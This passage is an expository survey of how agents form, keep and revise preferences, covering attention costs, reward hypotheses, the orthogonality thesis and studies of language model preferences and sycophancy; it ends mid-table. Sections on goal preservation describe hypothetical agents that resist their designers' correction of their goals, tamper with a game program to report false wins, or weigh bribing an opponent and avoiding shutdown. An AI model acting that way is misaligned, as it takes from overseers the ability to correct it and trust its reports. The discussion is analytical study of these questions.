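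In a slowly changing world, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they were quicker to abandon a hole that had disappeared or turn to a new one. Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent did better if it planned again whenever its target disappeared. That agent doesn't need to reconsider at regular intervals, because it responds to the one event that makes its plan useless.

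A rough calculation shows why the best interval varies. Suppose an agent checks its plan every k steps, and each check takes as long as m steps. At each step there is a small probability c that its target will vanish. Checking costs it m/k per step. When the target vanishes, the agent walks on for about k/2 steps before finding out, which costs it about ck/2 per step on average. Its total loss per step is therefore about

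m/k + ck/2

which is smallest when k = √(2m/c).

If a check takes two steps and the target has a 1 in 400 chance of vanishing at each step, the agent should check every 40 steps, and it loses about 0.1 of a step for each step it takes. If the chance rises to 1 in 100, it should check every 20 steps, and it loses about 0.2. If it kept checking every 40 steps, it would lose 0.25. Making the checks four times quicker would also halve the best interval.

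The best degree of stubbornness can differ even between agents with the same aim. When reconsidering takes a lot of effort or the world changes slowly, a reward maximiser may be as stubborn as Glukhov's entrepreneurs. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows how fast the world is changing. An agent that has to find this out must also spend time doing so.

### The cost of deciding

As a general rule, an agent should deliberate, or attend to a signal, when the expected improvement in its choice outweighs what it gives up to do so. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, apply this rule to habits, self-control and mental effort. In a typical case, a person keeps a hand in painfully cold water because an experimenter will pay them for it. Pulling the hand out is an automatic response, and suppressing it takes attention that the person could use for something else.

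On their account, the main downside of thinking is its opportunity cost, which is what the agent could have gained by using the same time and attention elsewhere. Suppose a man's usual lunch is worth 10 to him, and by thinking for three minutes he could find one worth 14. If his time normally brings him 2 per minute, he would give up 6 to gain 4, so he should order the usual. If his time brings him only 1 per minute, he would give up 3 to gain 4, so he should think. He should therefore think less about lunch on a day when he has better things to do, even though his preferences among the dishes are the same.

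Applying the rule exactly leads to a regress. To know whether to think about lunch, the man has to estimate how much thinking would improve his choice. That estimate takes time, so he should first decide whether it is worth making. That decision takes time too, so he should first decide whether to make it, and so on without ever choosing a lunch.

Boureau and colleagues suggest that brains decide how hard to think by using rough substitutes for the benefit of thinking and the reward given up while thinking. The average reward an agent has been receiving per unit of time stands in for the reward given up. The benefit depends on controllability, the extent to which the agent's choices affect what happens to it. One measure of controllability is the difference between the best outcome and a typical one. If three dishes are worth 8, 9 and 10, a careful choice gains only 1 on average over a random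 one. If they are worth 0, 5 and 10, it gains 5. The agent should think harder when controllability is high and average reward is low.

These substitutes stop the regress because the agent doesn't have to decide to compute them. It can adjust a running average each time it receives a reward, much as the mouse adjusted its estimate of the sound that preceded the cheese. Evolution, a programmer or earlier learning may have set the agent up to use such averages. One can still ask whether they are the right quantities to use, but the agent doesn't have to answer that before it acts.

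Average reward and a general sense of controllability can also mislead an agent. Boureau and colleagues observe that average reward ignores investments, such as the time an employer spends training a poor worker who will do better later. A general sense of controllability can carry over to situations where it doesn't apply. In learned helplessness, an animal that has repeatedly received inescapable shocks may not try to escape even when it can. It still feels the shocks but no longer treats them as a reason to look for a way out.

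Some experiments support the broader account. Boureau and colleagues cite findings that people avoid mental work less when it pays more, and that people who can divide their time between a demanding paid task and an easy unpaid one respond to wage changes as economists would predict. These results show that people count mental effort against a task, but they don't establish that the brain uses average reward to determine how much it counts.

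If Boureau and colleagues are right, the sufficiency claim becomes much stronger. Both substitutes come from the rewards an agent has received, so the agent can decide what to think about without any other kind of priority signal. A defender of priority signals would have to look for cases in which something interrupts an agent no matter how little reward its earlier interruptions brought.

### The possibilities an agent considers

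Filters and costs apply to options that have already come up. Someone planning tomorrow might ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out, and the question they ask may change what they do. In reinforcement learning, this way of dividing up situations and actions is called a state space. The division also affects which signals matter, because a signal can't change a choice if it is only about differences the agent doesn't consider.

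Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up possibilities. Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "meat or dairy?", and she may end up with a different meal than if she had asked, "spicy or not?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

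The obvious reply is that a state space is only a tool for pursuing what one values. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If a programmer rewards a robot for getting out of hedge mazes, the best state space for it is the one that leads to the best plans after subtracting the cost of using it:

value of a state space = expected value of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

A robot that has to find an exit needs a floor plan, while one that has to trim hedges needs to know their height. The reward and the environment determine which distinctions between states are useful, so the state space reflects the robot's values without adding to them.

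Another of Aronowitz's examples, with invented figures, illustrates the calculation. Hamza cares about birds and is choosing windows. Suppose double-glazed windows kill 4 birds a year on average and single-glazed ones 5, while windows with a visible coating kill 1 and those with a transparent coating 8. If he asks only about glazing, he buys double-glazed windows and can expect 4 deaths a year. If he asks about coatings, he can expect 1. Asking about coatings is therefore worth up to 3 more birds a year to him, minus any extra trouble it takes.

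Aronowitz denies that people divide up their experience according to present rewards in this way. She cites an experiment in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion. Other divisions come from doorways, surprises or a person's past. Redrawing them all whenever one's values changed would also take a lot of effort, so Masha may have good reason to keep her old categories after her beliefs change.

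The evidence establishes that people's categories have many sources, but the evidence that those categories are values is weaker. Aronowitz acknowledges that she knows of no study that has looked for past values in people's present categories. Masha's question could be a habit of thought that she would drop without regret. There would be more reason to say she still cared about the distinction between meat and dairy if she felt uneasy about a meal that mixed them, or kept the distinction when it was inconvenient.

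Similarly, on Aronowitz's account, Hamza would be ambivalent about birds if he consistently overlooked the window features that matter to them. It seems more natural to say that he cares about birds and is bad at buying windows. The account is more attractive in the case of Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, because his values would then be more coherent, though she isn't sure others will agree. But coherence alone would equally support giving up the habit. The habit clearly does bring signals about birds into decisions from which they used to be absent.

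Choices alone may not reveal whether someone ignores an option or dislikes it. According to *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026), a theory that puts no limits on attention can explain any pattern of choices by attention alone, whatever the person prefers. If someone orders tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, the theory can explain this by assuming that she notices only tea on 70% of occasions and only coffee on the rest, even if she prefers coffee.

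Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) show in *A Random Attention Model* that preferences can again be inferred if attention meets one condition. The condition is roughly that removing an option doesn't make people less likely to consider any given set of the remaining options. Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and juice, and the woman orders tea 60% of the time. When the café stops selling coffee, this falls to 50%. Losing coffee can't have made her less likely to choose tea on occasions when she wasn't considering coffee. So she must sometimes have considered both and chosen tea, which means she prefers tea to coffee. This inference depends on the condition, which might fail if seeing coffee on the menu reminds her of hot drinks.

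### Preferences formed through attention

Attention might also create preferences, and researchers have tried to build agents in which it does. An early system called Pepper learned to prefer whatever it experienced often, somewhat as people can come to like a tune they hear repeatedly. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) reports one odd result, in which Pepper agents in a changing simulated world came to strongly prefer looking at grey walls.

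Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2022) presented a successor called Nore in a workshop paper, *Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention*. The agent first learned a model of a small grid of ice, holes and goals. The researchers then froze the model so that only the agent's preferences could change. No square gave any external reward. The agent ran for 50 episodes of 100 steps each. After each episode, it mixed a random 30% of its real experiences with imagined ones, gave some of these memories more weight than others, and used the result to update its preferences for the next episode.

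Pepper's preferences grew stronger with exposure, whereas Nore's kept shifting until the last episode. Nore also explored more when the map changed at intermediate rates. An agent can therefore come to prefer some situations to others without anyone rewarding it for reaching them, and attending to different memories can produce different preferences.

But Nore still had objectives to maximise. Its planning favoured situations from which it expected to learn, and it updated its preferences by maximising their entropy, a measure of how widely they were spread. Neither objective was an external reward, but the agent could not revise either. The experiment also did not independently test whether the new preferences were worth having. Sajid and colleagues deliberately kept the environments simple, and left open how such an agent would behave where preferring the wrong things could harm it.

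## Whether intelligence includes revising one's goals

Nore had no way to evaluate whether its two objectives were good, whereas people sometimes question their own aims and occasionally give one up as a result. We could define intelligence to include or exclude this ability. Either definition leaves open whether changing its goals helps an agent, and whether an agent that could revise its basic preferences would have any motive to do so.

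### Why animals might have preferences at all

Some animals manage well with fixed responses to cues. Hair cells on a cockroach's head react to a gust of air and set the animal running, and enough of these gusts come from predators to make the response worthwhile. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* starts from the work of the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who calls such a mechanism a detection system. It works only where a simple cue reliably indicates what matters to the animal. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives the example of a reed warbler, for whom the look of an egg is an ambiguous cue because a cuckoo's egg in her nest can look very like her own. She does better to combine several cues, for instance by rejecting an egg if she has not yet laid any that season or has recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

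Sterelny used such cases mainly to explain why animals evolved something like beliefs. For preferences, he thought most animals could manage with a fairly fixed hierarchy of drives. He argued that signals from inside the body should be reliable, because the parts of one animal gain nothing by deceiving one another.

Spurrett replies that a body's signals are hard to interpret even when nothing in the body is deceptive. Sugar receptors also respond to sweeteners with no nutritional value. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose, but the lips have almost no cold receptors, so a person's sense of being cold has to combine very uneven signals.

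Spurrett's main argument is about choosing between actions. Each action has several kinds of cost, such as energy, water, time and danger, and may bring several kinds of benefit, such as food, rest or a mate. An animal can't count only calories, because it sometimes lacks water or time instead. It would choose more efficiently if it had internal states that put a single kind of value on each available action, and if those values changed with its needs and surroundings. When it was short of water, for example, actions likely to lead to water would go up in value. Spurrett calls these states preferences. They need not be conscious, and the animal need not have any idea of a goal.

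The alternative is for one behaviour to suppress another. Sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if they didn't release a hormone that inhibits feeding while they lay. The slug doesn't represent its eggs as bad food. The hormone is a very clear case of a priority signal, and it works well for its one purpose. Spurrett objects that relying on such arrangements everywhere would prevent trade-offs, since a tiny amount of one good would then outrank any amount of another.

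Suppose an animal smells a predator while it is feeding. The danger of staying is equivalent to a loss of 5, and the rest of the meal is worth 3 if the animal is well fed and 20 if it is starving. An animal with a fixed rule to flee gives up a net gain of 15 whenever it is starving. An animal that compares the values flees when it is well fed and stays when it is starving, but comparing takes energy and time. If that is equivalent to a loss of 2 on each occasion, comparing is better than always fleeing only if the animal is starving on more than 2 in 15 occasions.

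Spurrett's final claim allows for this. Preferences help animals that can use the same body parts for different purposes, in environments where simple cues are unreliable. Natural selection should favour preferences when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and they can evolve from the traits the animal's ancestors had.

He also concedes that no real animal has the complete and consistent ranking that the argument seems to support. Nerve cells encode amounts relative to a shifting baseline, which saves capacity but makes the apparent value of an option depend on what accompanies it. Animals also simplify by grouping options. They may choose between foraging and resting before comparing particular places to forage, and a strong enough sign of danger may trigger flight without any comparison. Many parts of the brain probably evaluate options at once, and their evaluations can conflict, as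 when someone who has given up a drug still turns towards things associated with it.

An animal built like this has both priority signals and values, but the priority signals mostly require fewer resources. This is a problem for the view that overriding a preference is the mark of intelligence. The argument better supports a weaker version of the selection claim, that an intelligent animal adjusts what it responds to as its needs change. Even then, the standard for judging these adjustments, roughly survival and reproduction, stays the same.

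The animal also does not need to reason about its needs. Spurrett points out that a program can use temporal-difference learning to learn which actions are better in which situations without a model of how the world works, and concludes that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He cautions that programmers often handle much of the perception for such programs. A chess program, for example, usually receives the position of every piece and does not have to recognise a bishop by looking.

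### Soldiers and generals

Reflecting on one's goals is a more demanding ability than re-ranking options according to one's thirst. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish two notions of intelligence, only one of which includes this ability. Instrumental intelligence is skill in finding means to given goals. General intelligence is the kind people have, and it includes the ability to question whether a task is the right one. They use the distinction to criticise a common argument that superintelligent machines could threaten human survival. The argument assumes that a machine could far exceed human intelligence and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first assumption is plausible only for general intelligence and the second only for instrumental intelligence.

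They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

These examples show intelligent people dropping one goal for the sake of another. The general never stops wanting to win the war, so her decision to withdraw is a change in a derived preference. Müller and Cannon need a case where someone revises a goal that isn't derived from another, and their best example is a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand. They say this person could think about this aim and revise it.

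Müller and Cannon imagine a program of superhuman intelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about such machines expect the program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it might win by bribing its opponent, but they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there. If it can consider being turned off and bribing its opponent, it seems arbitrary to deny that it could also consider whether winning is worth the trouble.

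Many problems are impossible to solve without questioning the goal. Suppose a government asks an adviser to end hunger in a region. She has to ask whether people need a varied diet or only enough calories, and whether it matters if the region depends on donated food. An adviser who never questioned the instruction might move the hungry people across the border and count that as success. But a good adviser questions the stated goal because she has a more basic one, which is to find out what the government wants or what would be good for the people in the region.

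The argument is stronger when no more basic goal settles the matter. A woman who wants a good life may not have decided how far it should include children, solitude or achievement. Reasoning about means won't help until she has made that goal more specific, and the goal is compatible with many ways of doing so. Something else has to break the tie, as it did for the student who came to prefer banking to teaching. For vague aims like hers, working out what to want is part of the problem. This doesn't show that an agent with a precise aim, such as having as many paperclips as possible, would ever find a reason to drop it.

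### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence might not include revising one's goals. His 2012 orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a basic preference. For example, a superintelligent machine could exist whose only final goal is to make paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill in instrumental reasoning, and Müller and Cannon accept the thesis on that reading.

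The thesis is about which agents are possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or equally easy to build into a machine. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence too. He accepts that a superintelligent machine must be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it surpasses people at every important kind of thinking, but he doubts that reflection would lead it to change them. If the paperclip maker asks whether it would do better to preserve ecosystems, the only standard it has for comparing the two goals while it deliberates is the number of paperclips. Changing goals would almost certainly mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

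The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than maximising paperclips. Callahan complained of the same kind of redescription in Stigler and Becker. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

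In discussing the Go program, Häggström distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true, and does not rely on redescription. The program, like a person, can consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. But if "matter" means "matter to the program", the thought that some things matter more is false, and intelligence should prevent the program from accepting it. Häggström suggests that people change their aims so readily partly because they don't know clearly what they ultimately want.

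Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes a similar distinction between ability and motive. A machine might give better answers than any philosopher about what one morally ought to do, and still have no wish to do it. Dung also considers why people seem to revise their final goals when such a machine would not. One suggestion is that people's final goals are drives like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very persuasive, because a hunger striker's cause matters to her for its own sake, and even if she is still hungry, her hunger no longer settles what she does. Dung's other suggestion is that people and machines may differ. In standard reinforcement learning, the same kind of system can become very good at maximising almost any reward function that provides enough feedback. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving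 in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need could also arise under almost any reward function.

All of these replies assume that an agent can judge its goals only by other things it wants. Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation.

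Even internalism may not help. Dung argues that it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then calmly kills everyone, an internalist concludes that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, because its words lack the connection with motivation that a real judgement requires. This doesn't make the machine any less intelligent.

The disagreement therefore depends on how one answers Hume's challenge. Müller and Cannon are right to expect general intelligence to undermine silly goals if reflection can reveal that something is worth wanting. But if reflection can only compare a goal with the agent's other preferences, an agent with a single precise goal has nothing to compare it with. One could refuse to call the paperclip maker fully intelligent because it never gives up its goal, but it would still be just as good at producing paperclips.

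### Goal preservation

Häggström's paperclip maker keeps its goal because keeping it leads to more paperclips. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that this motive should be very common. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it if its future self still pursues it. A capable agent should therefore want to protect its goals, even if nobody designed it to, just as it should want to protect its energy supply.

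There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes satisfy its current preferences better by replacing them, as Macintosh showed. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers in return to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because accepting would result in more paperclips than refusing.

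Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent evaluates the future in a particular way, an assumption that Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examine mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent takes an ordinary action at each step and chooses the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. Its utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each course of events so far, and it tries to maximise the discounted sum of these numbers.

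Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future event by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but ignores how changing itself would affect its later actions. A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but takes those effects into account.

Their example is a chess-playing program that receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With some invented figures, one can work out what each agent would do. Let γ be 0.9, so that a steady utility of c per move adds up to

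c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c

Suppose the program averages 0.6 per move if it keeps its utility function. If it switches, the new function will rate every outcome as perfect, so the program will have no reason to play well, and its average under the original function will fall to 0.1. Counting from the next move, the agents value their two options as follows.

| Agent | Keep | Switch | Choice |
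|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent uses the new function to judge the result of switching, so it expects 1 per move and a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as well as before, so it doesn't recognise that switching matters and might switch by accident. Only the realistic agent recognises that switching would reduce its total from 6 to 1, as measured by its current function.

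Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that gives the maximum to everything is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications that leave its present action the same. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It may still change itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that such an agent has some optimal policy that avoids self-modification. The newer theorem about realistic agents applies to all their optimal policies.

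Both conditions are necessary. The ignorant agent has the right standard but doesn't foresee what the change will do. Foresight alone isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues note that their result about hedonistic agents still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its later self will act. Such an agent could predict very well and still give itself a trivial goal, like someone who willingly enters the desire machine. Intelligence in the sense of good prediction and planning therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its goals or revise them. That depends on whether it judges the future by its present utility function or its future one, which is a separate feature of its design.

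The proof also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's ordinary actions, not to the modification itself. This excludes ultimatums and Macintosh's deterrence case. Suppose opponents could read the chess program's code and usually resigned to any program that no longer cared about winning, so that its average rose to 0.9. A realistic agent would compare 9 with 6 and switch goals.

Even when an agent keeps its goal, the result may be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. An agent built to refine its utility function as it learned more would want to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out another kind of cheating, in which an agent that would never alter its utility function tampers with the chessboard program so that it reports a win after every move.

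### Language models under pressure

Researchers have begun to look for stable preferences in language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing and are usually trained further to give more useful answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

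To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a certain value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict the answers, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

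Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the stamp collector's, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also retrained a model to match the views of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. The researchers changed the model's stated preferences, so this is not a case of a model reconsidering its own goals.

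Consistent answers to questions about outcomes are not by themselves evidence that a model is trying to bring those outcomes about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models produce better work when offered outcomes they had ranked highly. They did no better than a baseline without the offers, even when they could reason first. Other cues did affect the quality of their work, so the measure could detect a difference. The models' rankings guided their choices between "A" and "B" but apparently did not affect how well they worked, although one would expect a strong human preference to do so.

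Stable choices can also mislead us about an agent's attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which examines how models choose between safe and risky options, reports that larger and more sophisticated models answer much more consistently, but suggests that they may just be calculating expected value. Models that do the same calculation will agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, whatever their attitude to risk. In three purpose-built scenarios about plain quantities such as revenue or numbers of trips, with no stated consequence for a low result, changes in wording moved the models' valuations by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale. On this interpretation, the model decides afresh each time which standard applies, much as Srivastava's diner worked out his order from the menu.

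*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures how often a model comes to endorse a view that the user presses on it. The results depended heavily on the topic and the model.

| What the user pressed | Lowest rate of yielding | Highest rate of yielding |
|---|---|---|
| A stance on a contested policy | 0.4% (Grok-4.3) | 51.4% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| A value for an unknowable quantity | 0% (Qwen3.5-397B and Claude-Sonnet-5) | 35.6% (Gemini-3-Flash) |
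| A personal choice | 38.6% (Grok-4.3) | 99.5% (Gemini-3-Flash) |

On contested policy, 23 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. The models almost never gave way on clinical facts but endorsed most personal choices about wellbeing. In 53 of the 303 conversations in which a model offered crisis resources, it also endorsed the user's choice. Grok-4.3 was the firmest model on policy but still endorsed more than a third of personal choices, so a single trait of firmness can't explain the pattern. According to *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the resistance on questions without a verifiable answer comes from training.

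*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) made ten models commit to a choice when the stakes were high and time was short. Their priorities shifted from pleasure, exploration and tradition towards security, achievement and conformity. The shift was about as large as the one between rating values in the abstract and applying them to a concrete conflict. When asked instead for a negative view of each value, all ten models turned against six of them: stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. Two of these, achievement and conformity, had gained priority under pressure.

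One explanation of such shifts is that models lack anything to keep their priorities stable. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper without new experiments, argues that training for approval of individual replies can let the user's approval override accuracy and safety. It contrasts this with the human prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind despite distractions. But a model that yields to everybody might instead have a very stable preference for agreement. Its answers would then shift because its derived preferences change when it gets information about what the user wants to hear.

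During an ordinary conversation, a language model's learned parameters stay fixed and only the text it receives changes. It is therefore hard to avoid describing a model that supports a proposal, backs down under pressure and supports the proposal again in a new conversation as following one rule, like a forager that seeks salt when it is short of it. Everitt and colleagues would not count this as self-modification. In their framework, even a program that updates its value estimates as it learns follows a single policy, because one rule takes its whole history as input. To preserve a goal in Omohundro's sense, a model would have to foresee a change to its parameters and act to prevent it because of what its changed self would do. Refusing to back down in an argument doesn't require this, and a model that always backed down could still have a goal it would preserve in this way.

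## How reward maximisation explains changed preferences

Defenders of the sufficiency claim argue that an agent whose preferences appear to change is still maximising a fixed reward. Such an agent will choose different things, attend to different signals and drop its plans as its situation changes. In simple cases one can check this by arithmetic.

### The argument from rich environments

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that we can understand intelligence, with all its associated abilities, as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

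1. The natural world is so complex that an agent can get the most out of even a simple reward only by perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with other agents.
2. So an agent that maximises a simple reward in that world must do all these things.
3. Intelligence consists of abilities like these.
4. So maximising a simple reward is enough for intelligence.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it collects a round pebble. It can collect a few just by recognising them and picking them up, but to collect as many as possible it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machines and set up a company. It gets no reward for understanding tides, but understanding them helps it collect more pebbles. Silver and colleagues also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step. It discovered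 new opening sequences and learned to balance attack and defence, though it wasn't rewarded separately for either.

Premise 2 follows almost by definition from premise 1, so the argument depends mainly on premise 1. Glukhov points out that plants, which have more biomass than any other kind of organism, reproduce very successfully in the same world as squirrels. Silver and colleagues can reply that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, and that a squirrel's body and needs require more intelligence than a plant's do. But then a "rich" environment must mean one where that particular agent can't do well without much intelligence. We would need a way to recognise such environments other than by noticing that the agents in them are intelligent.

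The premise is plausible for the ability to select signals, because an agent with limited attention in a changing world will usually lose reward if it always responds to the same inputs. But the argument contains no similar reason to expect a reward maximiser to revise a basic preference.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an agent could acquire these abilities by trial and error. They do not guarantee how quickly it would learn, and they accept that someone could construct an environment in which it would fail to learn. They acknowledge that some knowledge has to precede learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so the knowledge it needs must come from evolution.

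### What a reward can express

The narrower reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. It matters here because an agent can't pursue an aim by maximising reward if no reward can express that aim.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out when the narrower hypothesis is true. It represents a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to be complete and transitive, and to meet three more conditions:

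- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if you rank A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for you as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in how much you want them by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

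If a ranking meets all the conditions except temporal indifference, one can give every history a utility u. The reward for each step can then be the amount that the step adds:

r = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, so a suitable reward always exists. However, that reward may depend on everything that has happened to the agent, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

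Temporal indifference allows the reward to depend only on the latest observation and action. Researchers call such a reward Markov. The utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Conversely, any ranking that a Markov reward expresses in this way meets all five conditions.

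Because γ(t) can't be negative, no first step can reverse the agent's ranking of what follows. This rules out some ordinary preferences, such as preferring fish the day after meat and meat the day after fish. What a diner with these preferences eats today reverses her ranking of tomorrow's dinners, so a reward that depends only on the current dish can't represent what she wants.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found similar limits in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they asked which tasks a designer could convey to a learning agent through reward. They assumed a finite environment and a reward that doesn't depend on history. Such a reward could not express, for example, the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

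Another of their examples has a short proof. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The designer wants it to press one colour in the first room and the other colour in the second, and doesn't mind which is which. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ those in the second. Both r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂ have to be greater than r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. But

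(r₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + r₂) = (r₁ + r₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

so the two acceptable policies can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

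A reward function can express both the grid task and the button task if the agent's situation includes its last action. The designer can then reward the agent for repeating its last move, or for pressing the colour it didn't press last time. A reward function can also express the diner's taste if her situation includes yesterday's dinner.

Memory doesn't help with every kind of aim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the reward hypothesis excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda, and remembering more won't help her choose.

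A strict priority breaks continuity. Suppose an animal would rather go hungry than accept any chance of death in return for a meal. Let A be safe and fed, B safe and hungry, and C dead. The animal prefers A to B, but it prefers B to every gamble between A and C, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. If a priority signal makes one concern outrank another no matter how much of the other is at stake, no single reward can express the resulting aim. This would be hard to detect, because a reward function with a large enough penalty for death would produce the same choices unless someone could offer the animal extremely small risks.

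*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also discusses a less absolute priority, in which an agent maximises one quantity while keeping the average of another at or above a limit. For example, a taxi firm might want as much income as possible, provided its average safety score is at least 0.

| Plan | Income | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
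| Coin toss between B and C | 4.5 | 0 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers the coin toss between B and C to the one between A and C, because both tosses meet the limit and the one with B earns more. This violates independence, so the firm isn't maximising the expected sum of any single reward, even though its aim is reasonable.

Using several rewards removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation. This still leaves the problem of what decides between the rewards.

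### One reward function, two rankings

The forager whose preference changed from sugar to salt is an easier case than the taxi firm. A single Markov reward can express the forager's preferences if the state includes the condition of its body. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| Condition of the forager | Sugar | Salt |
|---|---|---|
| Replete (it has plenty of salt) | 1 | −1 |
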